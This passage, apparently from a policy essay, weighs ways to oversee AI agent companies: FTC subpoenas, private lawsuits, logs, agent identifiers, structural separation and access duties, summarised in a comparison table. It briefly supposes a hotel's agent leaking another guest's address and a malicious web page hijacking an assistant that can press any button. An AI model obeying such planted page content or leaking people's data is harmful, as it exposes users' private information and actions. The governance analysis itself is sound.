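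The Federal Trade Commission can demand evidence under its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A lab can challenge a subpoena in court, but it can't revoke the FTC's access as it might revoke an auditor's. An investigation can also end in a binding order, though Facebook's case shows how long a company may violate one before the FTC acts.

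The FTC may not be fully independent. Its chairman helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so one official is both investigating labs and helping to run a voluntary program with them. This might give the task force's requests more weight, but it could also lead a company to expect gentler treatment if it cooperates.

Private lawsuits can force disclosure too. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape liability by saying that its model acted autonomously. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, outsiders may see records that no app store could demand.

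### When two companies' agents meet

Suppose a dot negotiates a refund with a hotel's agent, and the hotel's agent reveals another guest's address. OpenAI supplied the dot's model and harness. The hotel may have rented its agent from a software company that runs another company's model on a third company's cloud. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem, because each company has part of the responsibility and part of the information. The AI Act requires providers to pass information down the chain, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough to solve the problem, since agents widen the gap between what a model's developer knows and what the organization using the agent can find out.

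An integrated lab has fewer parties involved on its own side, so the hotel at least knows whom to call about the dot. But neither OpenAI nor the hotel can inspect the other's agent. Reid and colleagues argue that individual organizations and voluntary coalitions can't close some of these gaps. Identifiers would let each side record which agent it had dealt with, and matching logs would help an investigator reconstruct the conversation. Someone would still need the authority to demand both logs, which neither the accord nor a customer contract provides.

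### Separate the layers, or open them?

Governments could go further and bar one company from owning certain layers, a policy known as structural separation. In 1906, for example, Congress prohibited American railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, partly because a railroad that owned a coal mine could favor its own coal over a competitor's. But the Supreme Court decided in 1909 that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company in which it held stock, which made the rule much easier to avoid.

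A similar rule might bar an AI lab from running its own payment system. An outside payment company would then see every purchase, could refuse any of them and would earn its money from transactions. The lab couldn't get around a refusal by processing the payment itself. Unlike auditors and logs, separation also weakens the lab's motive to favor its own products.

The arrangement would work only if the lab couldn't choose the most lenient payment company. Separation could also lose some of the benefits of integration. If the law had divided Cowork's virtual machine, tokens and API among three companies, each might have waited for the others to fix the leak. It's also hard to say where a model ends and its harness begins, so companies would fight over the boundary for years.

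Access duties require the owner to let outsiders inspect its systems or connect to them, without changing who owns them. The lab can keep its view of whole sessions while an outsider sees them too. The disadvantage is that the owner still controls access. Meta reopened WhatsApp to rival assistants only for a fee, and a lab could similarly supply logs that were late, incomplete or unreadable. Regulators would have to keep checking that the owner complied.

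The case for separation is strongest for payments and identity checks, where outside companies already do the work and a refusal can prevent irreversible harm. It's much weaker for the harness, where a duty to give outsiders access seems better, because splitting the harness from the model would lose useful evidence and the outsider running it might know very little.

### Does opening the stack make it less secure?

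Companies that must give outsiders access to their systems object that attackers could exploit the same access. Apple made this argument in December 2024, when it said Meta had requested access to 15 iPhone technologies under the Digital Markets Act. Apple warned that granting all the requests could let Meta read a user's messages and emails. Meta replied that Apple raised baseless privacy concerns whenever someone accused it of anticompetitive behavior.

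Apple's warning is a serious one for agents, because a malicious web page could hijack a rival assistant that had permission to read the screen and press any button. The law lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. A platform could therefore require a rival's agent to use the same sandbox and confirmation prompts as its own, but it would have trouble justifying protections that its own agent didn't need.

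The objection is weaker against inspection than against connection, because a customer that receives a log can't use it to control anything. But logs contain private information, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. The risk of theft is greater when auditors can read a lab's source code. A lab can reduce that risk by making auditors work on its own computers, but it could then see which files they opened. An auditor investigating the lab's leaders would need a way to read files without the leaders knowing, which the accord doesn't provide.

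The table applies the four questions to each remedy. Where practice varies, the answers describe the usual arrangement.

| Remedy | What does the outsider see? | Can it refuse or stop anything? | Who pays it? | Can the lab withdraw its access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor under the accord | Potentially internal models, code and training data | No, it reports to the board | Usually the lab | Yes, subject to contract and embarrassment |
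| Live log export | Recorded actions of the customer's own agents | Not by itself, but the customer can react sooner | The customer | Yes, unless a contract forbids it |
| Open-source sandbox code | The published code, but not necessarily the running copy | No | Mostly volunteers, or the lab through bounties | It can stop publishing new versions |
| Customer-held credentials | Each request for access to the customer's systems | Yes, on those systems | The customer | It can drop support, but can't take the keys |
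| Verifiable agent identifiers | Which lab's agent is visiting | Yes, on that website | The website | It can stop signing, and the site can then refuse it |
| Incident reporting | What the lab detects and reports | No, but a report may prompt officials to act | Taxpayers | Not lawfully if a statute requires reports |
| Protected researcher access | The agent's behavior in tests | No, but researchers can publish | Grants and universities | Not if a regulator approves the researchers |
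| FTC inquiry | Documents and testimony it demands | Yes, through orders and courts, but slowly | Taxpayers | No, though it can go to court |
| Access for rival assistants | The features they connect to | No, but users can switch to them | Their own customers | Only on justified security grounds |
| Structural separation | Whatever passes through the separate layer | Yes, at that layer | Users, merchants or the lab | No, but it may be able to switch providers |
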